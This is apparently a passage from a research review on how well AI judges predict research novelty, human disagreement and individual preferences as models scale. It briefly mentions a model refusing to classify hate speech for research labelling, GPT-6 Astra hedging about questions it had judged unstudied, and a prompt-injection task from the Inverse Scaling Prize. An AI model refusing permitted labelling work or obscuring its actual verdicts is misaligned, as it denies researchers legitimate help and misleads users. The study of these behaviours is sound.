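Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that more capable models were clearly better at judging novelty. Zyskind asked models to grade the novelty of research ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference, which reviewers had already graded. Each model's score was how often it gave a better grade to an idea that reviewers rated highly than to one they rated poorly, with ties counting half. As with pairwise accuracy, guessing would score 50%. Six leading models averaged 68%. Across 18 models, the correlation between this score and a public index of general capability was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.93.

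Newer models may judge the ideas well because they remember the papers. When Zyskind asked the leading models which published work had addressed each idea, they seemed to recognize 72% of the ideas with the top grade and 33% of those with the bottom grade. But their accuracy was about the same on ideas they recognized (67%) and ideas they didn't (68%). Memory is therefore a less likely explanation for the 68% average, although the correlation with capability might not hold without the familiar papers.

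A second experiment gave 22 models the same list of papers and asked whether earlier work had answered a research question. More capable models were again more accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. But when the models gave ordinary advice instead of a yes or no, the more capable ones were less likely to state plainly that a new question was still open. Using its own searches, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new questions to be unstudied, but said so clearly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The rest mostly hedged, typically by saying that related work had answered most of the question. Whether capability appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether a developer grades the verdicts or the advice.

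The range of models may partly explain why Zyskind found a trend and Baig and colleagues didn't. Zyskind's 22 models include much older and weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B, whereas every model in TASTE was recent and fairly strong when tested. A trend is harder to see in a narrow range. In Zyskind's own data, the correlation between capability and the gap between verdicts and advice fell from 0.81 to 0.59 among the 16 current models alone. The tasks also differ, since a proposal's novelty doesn't guarantee that it is worth doing.

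Capability helps most clearly when experiments, rather than people's opinions, determine the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It scored models by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The strongest of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final results, they have improved steadily, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

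Choosing what to study seems to be harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals matched the fields' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches much less closely. These two studies test whether models can come up with ideas, and a model that can't produce a good question may still recognize one. But they fit with TASTE because all three compare AI with expert opinion about what is worth doing.

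### Learning one scientist's taste

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of research judgment. Language models proposed hypotheses based on puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The scientists who wrote those papers, and so knew the problems best, were each asked to rate five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each comparison is between two hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so it reflects an individual preference.

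Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, gave almost every hypothesis a score just above the middle of the scale. No correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely changed the spread. The judges did better when asked to compare two hypotheses directly, getting 53 to 61% of pairs right, which is close to the top half of the range on TASTE. The test set had 5,000 pairs before ties were removed, so even 53% is probably better than guessing, unlike most of the TASTE scores. However, the results of the direct comparisons changed when the researchers rephrased the question without altering its meaning.

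Bao and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with 14B parameters on the scientists' preferences, using the Bradley–Terry method with an added term for how far apart the two ratings were. It beat leading judge models by up to 27%, and it agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agreed with each other. A 14B model can therefore learn expert preferences that much stronger general models fail to predict when prompted. They trained only one size of model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would do better. Models trained on only one quality, such as novelty, predicted the others poorly.

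## Model size and predicting how people disagree

A judge that knows nothing about Ines can still try to predict how many people will prefer the eight-week running plan to the short answer, such as 60 in 100. Developers can use such predictions to send contested cases to human reviewers, or to avoid training a chatbot as if everyone agreed. Larger models usually predict disagreement better than smaller ones, but size improves these predictions less consistently than it improves predictions of the majority's choice.

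Judges are also least reliable where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers. Scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less with the average human rating on answers where the raters disagreed. Part of this drop is probably a statistical artifact, because the averages for contested answers tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, and a narrower range lowers correlation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models' agreement with a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people, so comparing several models' verdicts is an easy way to find contested cases.

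### Two measures of predicted disagreement

Most of the evidence comes from labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hateful. For each post, the model estimates p, the share of annotators who say yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to compare the model's estimate with p.

Variance correlation is the correlation, across all posts, between the variance of the labels and the variance implied by the model's estimates. The variance of the labels is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 at an even split. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the estimated share and the actual share, so lower is better, despite the name.

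The table works through three invented posts, with variances in brackets.

| Post | People who call it hateful | Judge A's estimate | Judge B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (0.16) | 60% (0.24) | 100% (0) |
| 2 | 60% (0.24) | 70% (0.21) | 20% (0.16) |
| 3 | 10% (0.09) | 30% (0.21) | 0% (0) |
| Distributional alignment | | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Variance correlation | | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Judge A's gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.17. Judge B's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.23. Judge A is therefore closer to the actual shares on average, but its variances are nearly the same for every post, so they can't be used to tell which post divides people most. Judge B predicts the wrong majority for the second post but correctly identifies it as the most contested, so it would be the better choice for deciding which posts need a human reviewer.

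Neither measure distinguishes a range of mild opinions from two opposed camps. For rating scales, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

Ratings split evenly between the two ends of the scale score 1, while ratings that are 30% low, 40% middle and 30% high score 0.36. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The models' predicted variances correlated with the actual ones at 0.29 to 0.45, but the models often underestimated the opposition on the most polarized texts.

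Small numbers of annotators limit how well any judge can score. If people overall are split 50/50, a judge that predicts exactly 50% will still miss the split among five annotators by 19 points on average. Careless answers add more noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time.

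### Larger models on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers

Ni and colleagues tested chat models and reasoning models at five sizes from 8B to 671B. The models estimated the share of annotators who would call a post hateful, prefer one of two chatbot answers, or find positive, negative or ambiguous emotion in a Reddit comment. Each of these five data sets had 1,000 random items and 200 items on which a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

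The chat models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers tested every model with and without five examples in the prompt. For each of the 30 combinations of data set, reasoning method and prompt, they correlated performance with the logarithm of model size.

| Task | Combinations in which larger models tended to do better |
|---|---|
| Predicting the majority label | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
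| Variance correlation, random items | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Distributional alignment, random items | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Distributional alignment, divided items | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

Ni and colleagues report all four trends as statistically significant, but the last is weak, since 17 of 30 combinations is close to the 15 expected by chance. Their test also accounts for the strength of each correlation, but it treats the 30 combinations as independent even though they reuse the same ten models. The trend on divided items also depends on the type of model. Larger reasoning models did better in eight of ten combinations, while larger chat models that reasoned step by step did better in three of ten.

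The chatbot comparisons most closely resemble a reward model's task. Larger models tended to identify the contested pairs better in all six combinations, but the highest variance correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed.

### The drop on negative emotions

Scaling was significantly negative only on the negative emotions data set, where larger models tended to be worse at predicting disagreement about the random comments. The table shows variance correlation without examples in the prompt.

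| Size and family | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Llama | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 14B, Qwen | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 32B, Qwen | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 70B, Llama | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 671B, DeepSeek | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The five sizes come from three model families, and performance falls most steeply at the switch to DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek's models, five of the six correlations between size and performance on this measure become positive, the exception being the one for reasoning models with examples. DeepSeek's models also use only about 37B of their parameters for each token. So the result is better evidence that DeepSeek's models do badly on this data set than that large models do.

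Across all five data sets, the larger model had the higher variance correlation in 27 of 30 comparisons between the 8B and 70B Llama models, and in 22 of 30 between the 14B and 32B Qwen models. On the divided items, however, the larger model's estimated shares were closer to the human ones in fewer than half of the comparisons. Larger models seem better at predicting whether people will disagree, but no better at estimating the split when they do. The Llama comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of size, because the 8B chat model is Tülu 3.1, which had different chat training. Tülu replaced Meta's own 8B model, which refused to classify hate speech.

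Correlations based on five models are also very imprecise. A correlation across five points must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the 30 correlations on divided items does.

The divided items also reward answers near 50%, which weakens them as a test. At least a third of the annotators are on each side, so a judge that always answered 50% would never miss by more than 17 points. The average error was larger than that in all but about five of the 150 results from the language models. A model could therefore improve on these items just by moving its answers closer to 50%, but that would hurt it on the random items, where people often agree.

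### Reasoning helps some models and hurts others

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a chat model of the same size and family. On divided items, the reasoning model's estimates were closer to the human shares than the chat model's in 18% of 50 comparisons. On random items, they were closer in 62%.

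One would expect this pattern from models that give more extreme estimates, because such estimates are right when people agree and wrong when they don't. The researchers read 40 hate-speech cases on which DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models differed most, and found that the chat model usually predicted more disagreement. Their explanation is that reasoning models make predictions as if every annotator applied the guidelines in the same way.

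Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since step-by-step prompting brought ordinary chat models closer to the human shares in 70% of comparisons on divided items. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. These results also aren't a clean test of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because DeepSeek trained the four smaller reasoning models to imitate text generated by its largest one.

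Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to a consumer survey and found that reasoning appeared to narrow the range of simulated answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning for questions on which people's answers varied more (correlation 0.50). But the models' answers matched the human distribution less well than one group of people matched another. The length of the reasoning may therefore indicate disagreement that is not reflected in the final answer.

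### Small models trained on human labels

A small model trained on a few thousand human labels can predict disagreement better than a much larger model. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, which are models that read text but don't generate it, to predict the share of annotators who would say yes. Both encoders have fewer than half a billion parameters, and each was trained on 1,250 to 2,000 items per task. The table compares one of them, DeBERTa, with the best language model on each data set.

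| Variance correlation | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Best language model | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

DeBERTa's lead on four of the data sets is impressive because the second row takes the best of 30 results on each. Its failure on chatbot answers matters more for reward models. The other encoder, ModernBERT, also learned almost nothing about which chatbot answers divide people, with a variance correlation of 0.003. Yet its average error on the divided chatbot pairs was only 0.09, about half that of the best language model. It probably predicted a share close to 50% for nearly every pair, which gives a low error on pairs that divide people.

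*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with all 28 labels in the same collection of Reddit comments. The researchers measured the mismatch between human and model labels on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A small fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 0.30, while four general models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. The paper concludes that closing the gap takes training on similar data, "not model scale", but the experiment didn't test scale. Two of the general models have about 8B parameters, and the other two are commercial models of undisclosed size. The comparison may also favor RoBERTa, because the researchers drew their test comments from the whole collection, which includes RoBERTa's training data.

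### Asking for a percentage

Inoshita and colleagues estimated each model's distribution by asking for a label 40 times and counting the answers. This tends to understate disagreement, because chat models often give the same answer when asked again. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model to answer opinion questions as a particular kind of person, 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. The model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the combinations.

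Models predict disagreement much better when asked directly for percentages. On items that divide people, stated percentages did better than repeated sampling in 98% of Ni and colleagues' comparisons. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found mismatches of about 0.04 for stated percentages on an international values survey, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. These improvements are larger than most differences between model sizes, so studies of model size should ask every model for predictions in the same way.

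Better predictions of individuals don't guarantee a better distribution either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that some prompt changes improved individual predictions fairly consistently across models, but their effect on the overall distribution varied by model.

### Simulated surveys by model size

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 data sets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. The score compares a model's error with the error from assigning equal shares to every answer:

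score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares)

For a question with two answers, the error is the gap between the predicted and actual shares. If people split 80/20 and the model predicts 70/30, its error is 0.1. Predicting equal shares would give an error of 0.3, so the model's score is 67. The published scores use the equal-shares error averaged over each data set. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0 overall. The table shows base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the chat models that developers make from them.

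| Family | Size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| | 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| | 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| | 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| | 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| | 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| | 405B | – | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| | 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| | 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| | 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| | 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

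Among the chat models, scores rise with every increase in size except from Gemma 12B to 27B, where the difference isn't significant. Several small chat models do worse than predicting equal shares. The largest base models from Llama and Gemma score slightly below the next size down, but Llama's drop may be an artefact of running the 70B base model at lower numerical precision than the 8B one to save memory. In a check on an 8B chat model, the lower precision raised the error by 0.010, more than the 0.004 gap between the two base models.

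The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so it was still closer to equal shares than to the human answers. A reasoning budget lowered Claude's score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1. The benefit Ni and colleagues found for chat models therefore doesn't extend to every kind of question.

### Chat training on consensus and divided questions

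Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their chat versions. Chat training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. The chat models did worse than the base models once normalized entropy passed about 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly 75 to 25.

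The reported correlation between disagreement and the benefit of chat training is −0.94, but it describes averages over groups of questions and would be weaker for individual ones. The researchers took the base models' predictions from the probabilities they assigned to each answer but asked the chat models to state percentages, so part of the difference could come from the method. A base model that spreads its probabilities widely by default would also score well on questions that divide people, even if its predictions didn't depend on the question.

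Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, offer better evidence that chat training can make models less accurate at prediction, because they tested base and chat models in the same way. They gave the base and chat versions of three models a few examples from a task, often one person's earlier answers, and had each version predict the next answer. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting a person's preferences between chatbot answers, the task closest to what chat models learn in training.

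### A controlled test without chat training

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) separates scale from differences between model families by testing 85 base models with the same architecture and training text. The models had 0.2B to 12B parameters and predicted how particular groups, such as older rural women in one country, answered the World Values Survey. The error in their predictions fell steadily as training compute grew a hundredfold, and compute explained 85% of the variation in error. This result is about compute rather than size alone, because the researchers chose the best balance between model size and amount of training text for each compute budget. Still, it is the strongest evidence that scale improves predictions of how opinions are distributed.

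The improvement may differ by population. Among 35 other base models with up to 70B parameters, general capability explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The link between capability and accuracy was weaker for places whose cities appeared less often in a sample of training text.

Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times more compute could bring the mismatch for Myanmar close to zero. This estimate seems optimistic because it extends a trend from small models far beyond their range. Some groups also have as few as 30 respondents, so even a perfect model wouldn't match their recorded answers exactly.

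Larger models were no better at predicting some kinds of human behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5B to 8B parameters on psychology experiments, and examined five where scale had helped least. Larger models were still no better on four of these, including one about risky choices. With the same fine-tuning, larger models did do better on two comparison experiments, so a lack of training data is unlikely to explain the result.

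*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in 15 social-science studies. Three frontier commercial models distorted the distribution of answers more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that is weaker on general tests. In one study, each of the three gave the same answer for every simulated participant under the same conditions. Size may not explain these results, because the frontier models differ from Qwen in many other ways and simulating people one at a time is known to produce repeated answers. A model that the researchers trained on human behaviour had an error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the models without that training.

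## Do larger models favour generic quality more strongly?

Larger models usually predict the majority's choice better, but their record on individual preferences is mixed. One possible explanation is that they give more weight to generic quality, meaning the correctness, relevance and clarity that most people welcome, even when there are signs that a particular person wants something else. This fits some results on pooled preferences, but it doesn't explain the clearest drop on individual preferences, which was InternLM2's on questions about society.

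### The weighted-preference model

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B by adding two numbers. The first is g, how much better A is by general standards, multiplied by a weight w. The second is u, how strongly the judge's evidence about this person favours A, which is negative if the evidence favours B:

score gap = w × g + u

In the running example, suppose the eight-week plan is generically better by 1, while Ines's history favours the short answer by 1.5. At w = 1, the gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the judge correctly picks the short answer. At w = 2, the gap is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the judge picks the plan. Its predicted chance that Ines prefers the plan rises from 38% to 62% under the Bradley–Terry formula, although its evidence about Ines has not changed.

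A larger judge may also infer more from that evidence. If it reads Ines's history as favouring the short answer by 2.5, the gap at w = 2 is −0.5, and it again correctly picks the short answer. The explanation therefore holds only if the weight on generic quality grows faster than the judge's ability to infer individual preferences.

A higher w helps when the user shares the general preference, because misreading the user's history then affects the judgment less. The model therefore predicts that larger judges do better on agreement pairs, where the user prefers the generically better answer, and worse on conflict pairs, where the user prefers the other one. The overall result depends on the mix of pairs, as these invented figures show.

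| | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreement pairs | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on conflict pairs | 60% | 45% |
| Test with 80% agreement pairs | 76% | 81% |
| Test with 60% agreement pairs | 72% | 72% |
| Test with 40% agreement pairs | 68% | 63% |

The same two judges would show a gain from size, no change or a drop, depending on who chose the pairs.

If the judge has no information about the user, u is zero and the gap is w × g. Doubling w doubles the gap without changing which answer wins. In its simplest form, the explanation can therefore account for greater overconfidence in a judge without user profiles, but not for lower accuracy.

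For accuracy to change, something else must affect the scores, such as random error or a liking for long answers, so that a heavier weight on generic quality changes some verdicts. Suppose the judge picks the generically better answer in a share s of pairs, and the user prefers that answer in a share a. If s is the same for agreement and conflict pairs, accuracy is

a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Without user profiles, accuracy rises with s whenever a is above one half, so a stronger generic preference lowers accuracy only if most pairs are conflict pairs.

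### Evidence that fits

Reward models learn preferences that carry over from one subject to another. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model only on StackExchange's mathematics board, it predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the whole site. It is harder to tell whether larger models give such preferences more weight.

WorldPM's larger models disagreed more with evaluators who like long answers. This result fits the explanation if generic quality means substance. But many people like longer answers, and if generic quality includes length, the result counts against it, because the larger models relied less on length. Unless researchers define generic quality before they look at the results, they can make almost any drop fit the explanation.

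Ni and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to treat all annotators alike in 85% of the 40 cases they read, which suggests that it gives generic quality a lot of weight. But the chat model they compared it with is the same size, so the difference between the two comes from training rather than size. They also chose cases where the two models' predictions diverged, so 85% isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

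The weighted model also implies that people with unusual tastes are harder to predict. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Without examples, the model exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. The researchers conclude that alignment is easier when an expert already judges much as the model does, but their fine-tuning results don't support this. After training on a few of each expert's scores, accuracy was still 34% for the expert the model had matched best, but it rose from 9% to 46% for one it had matched poorly. Across the nine experts, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning is only about 0.1. An initial mismatch may therefore be easy to correct. Because the experiment used only one model size, it can't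 show whether the initial mismatch is greater in larger models.

### Calibration where people disagree

*Artificial Hivemind* uses "calibration" to mean the correlation between models' scores and average human ratings, which was weaker on disputed answers. The word usually means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Doubling all of a model's scores wouldn't change the correlation, so the correlation can't detect a model that has simply become more confident.

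Ordinary calibration can also miss disagreement. Ni and colleagues point out that if 60% of people choose one answer and the majority counts as correct, a model that is certain of that answer is perfectly calibrated.

The detailed results in *Artificial Hivemind* give little evidence that size has an effect. In one part of the study, 25 people compared the two answers in each of 500 pairs. The table shows how well several models' score gaps correlated with the human ratings on all the pairs and on the 325 most disputed ones.

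| Model | All 500 pairs | 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 language model, 0.5B | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 language model, 72B | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The 8B reward model beats both 70B ones, but the three come from different developers, so the gap may not be due to size. Its lead is also smaller on the disputed pairs, whereas it should be larger there if larger models favoured generic quality more strongly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a 144-fold increase in size made almost no difference. However, those scores measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, which isn't the same as asking it for a verdict.

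*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the study's better-known claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. It doesn't re-examine the comparison with human ratings, so its criticism doesn't affect the results above.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, popularised the idea that larger models may rely too heavily on what they already know. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from 99 submissions and attributes larger models' worse performance on four of them to a "strong prior", in which patterns learned in training compete with the instructions in the prompt.

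In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake, but larger models more often correct it. In Memo Trap, the model has to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. In Redefine, the model is given a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π standing for 462, and has to answer a question that depends on it. In Prompt Injection, the model has to follow an earlier instruction to ignore a later one.

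Wrong labels can't explain these results, since human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every example they saw. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt, much as a judge with a high w would rely on generic quality despite evidence about the user. They use "larger" to mean trained with more computing power, which can come from more data as well as more parameters. The tasks also differ from personalized judging because the prompt states exactly what to do, while a user's history only hints at what the user prefers.

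Some of these declines reversed in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540B parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap fell and then recovered. Performance on Redefine and Prompt Injection kept falling, but when the prompt included one solved example, performance stayed flat on Redefine and fell and then recovered on Prompt Injection.

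Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models become good at an easier, misleading version of a task before larger ones learn to ignore it. They didn't test this idea, and larger models often regained only part of the lost performance. On Resisting Correction, the largest model did at best about as well as the smallest. For preference judges, this history is a reason not to assume that a drop between 7B and 20B continues to 70B, and to check whether a little evidence about the user removes the drop.

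### The human ratings in Personalized RewardBench

InternLM2's results directly test the explanation, because Ma and colleagues had human raters score every answer in the benchmark from 1 to 5 on three generic qualities and on how well it met the user's rubric. Each cell gives the average score for the chosen answers, then for the rejected ones.

| Domain | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | User's rubric |
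|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected answers differ only in how well they suit the user. Both score well on general quality, but the chosen answers score higher in all nine comparisons. A judge that followed generic quality more closely should therefore do better on this benchmark. But InternLM2 20B, which beats the 7B model on RewardBench, does worse than the 7B model here, most of all on society, where the chosen answers have their largest lead in helpfulness.

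Averages can hide a minority of conflict pairs, but their number is limited because ratings stop at 5, so a rejected answer can only outscore a chosen answer rated below 5. On society, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness, so if raters gave whole numbers, at most about 3% of those answers scored below 5. The same reasoning gives limits of about 2% for relevance and 1% for factuality. The rejected answer can therefore be better on at least one of the three qualities in at most about 6% of pairs.

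The 20B model's accuracy on society is 7.8 points lower than the 7B model's. Even if the 7B model got every society conflict pair right and the 20B model got every one wrong, those pairs would account for only about 6 points of the drop. Conflict pairs could account for up to about 12 points on lifestyle and 18 on art, where the drops are smaller, so the ratings alone don't rule out the explanation there.

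The ratings may overstate the difference in generic quality. One person scored each answer on all four scales, and may have rated an answer as less helpful because it ignored what the user wanted. But if the answers were equal in generic quality, giving generic quality more weight wouldn't favour either one, so something else would have to explain the drop.

The 20B model might also have learned a standard for good answers that differs from the raters'. The problem would then be the standard itself, rather than too much weight on qualities most people welcome.

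### Are larger models harder to steer?

If larger judges gave generic quality more weight relative to information about a user, that information should change their verdicts less. Most available results suggest the opposite. In tests by Ryan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, larger judges generally gained more from well-prepared information about a user.

However, those tests may have left out the pairs that matter most. Selecting pairs on which AI judges disagreed probably removed many in which one answer was obviously better in generic quality. A high w does the most damage in such pairs when the user prefers the other answer.

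*CLASH* (2025) tested whether models can judge high-stakes dilemmas from different perspectives. Larger models were significantly more steerable overall, while smaller ones were more likely to be easier to steer towards one value than towards a competing one. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) added statements of an attitude to the prompt and measured how far the model shifted. More advanced models generally shifted further and levelled off after fewer statements. That study compared models by capability, not size alone, and neither study asked models to predict a user's choice between two answers.

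The main result in the other direction comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which changed models' internal activity instead of their prompts. It identified a pattern of activity that tracked a model's preferences, then strengthened or weakened that pattern. The effect on choices was about 15 times smaller in Qwen3.5 122B than in Gemma 3 27B, even though the pattern predicted preferences better in the larger model. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and the Qwen model is a mixture of experts, where this kind of intervention tends to have less effect. The result isn't good evidence that larger models ignore information about a user in the prompt.

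Personal and general tastes may also rarely conflict strongly when they differ mostly in style. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated the average user's tastes and how each individual's differed from them, then turned the largest differences into instructions for six models. By the average user's standards, the tailored answers ranged from 0.23 points worse to 0.02 points better than the same model's ordinary answers. Even at 0.23 points worse on the Bradley–Terry scale, an average user would still prefer the tailored answer 44% of the time. A judge would have to weight generic quality very heavily to reject many such answers for the users they were written for.

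### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would compare models of several sizes from one family. People who know nothing about the user would judge which of two answers is generically better, and the user would choose between the same two answers. Researchers would then score the models separately on pairs where the two choices agree and pairs where they conflict, varying how much evidence about the user the models receive.

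Researchers would need to identify the conflict pairs before running the models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10B parameters beat models with at least 70B by 66% to 42% on 115 benchmark problems. But its researchers picked those 115 from 1,485 because the smaller models had done better on them, so a large gap was inevitable. Defining conflict pairs as the ones a larger judge gets wrong would have the same flaw.

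The table shows how a larger judge's accuracy should compare with a smaller one's under four explanations. In the last column, the evidence is just strong enough for the smaller judge to side with the user more than half the time.

| What changes with size | Agreement pairs, no evidence | Conflict pairs, no evidence | Conflict pairs, some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on generic quality | Higher | Lower | Lower |
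| Better recognition of generic quality, same weight | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Better use of evidence about the user | Same | Same | Higher |
| More random error | Lower | Higher, towards 50% | Lower |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, so a test without user profiles can't distinguish between them. InternLM2 20B's drop on society looks most like the last row, since nearly all of the society pairs are agreement pairs or ties in generic quality.

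Varying the amount of evidence would also measure the weight, w, that a judge gives to generic quality. Suppose each of Ines's past choices adds 0.5 in favour of the short answer, and the plan is generically better by 1. A judge with w = 1 switches to the short answer after three choices, when the evidence reaches 1.5. A judge with w = 2 needs five. If larger judges needed more choices on conflict pairs, that would support the explanation, provided they predicted the user at least as well as smaller ones on pairs with no generic winner. Otherwise, they might need more choices because they read the history badly.

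The evidence has to be in a form that judges can use. Lin and colleagues made small, targeted changes to a model to match each of nine experts, and adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of them. Ni and colleagues found that five labelled examples worsened predictions of how people divide over chatbot answers in all 15 comparisons, but improved predictions about hate speech in 12 of 15. A good experiment would therefore try several kinds of evidence and include another user's history as a control. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* used a similar check, scoring tailored answers by the tastes of someone they weren't written for.

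By the earlier estimate, detecting a five-point drop takes about 620 shared pairs, and here all of them would have to be conflict pairs, in which the user's preference goes against generic quality. If a quarter of ordinary pairs are conflicts, researchers would have to collect about 2,500 pairs. Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 pairs, but too few of them are conflicts for this test.

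## Do training data and training methods explain the drops?

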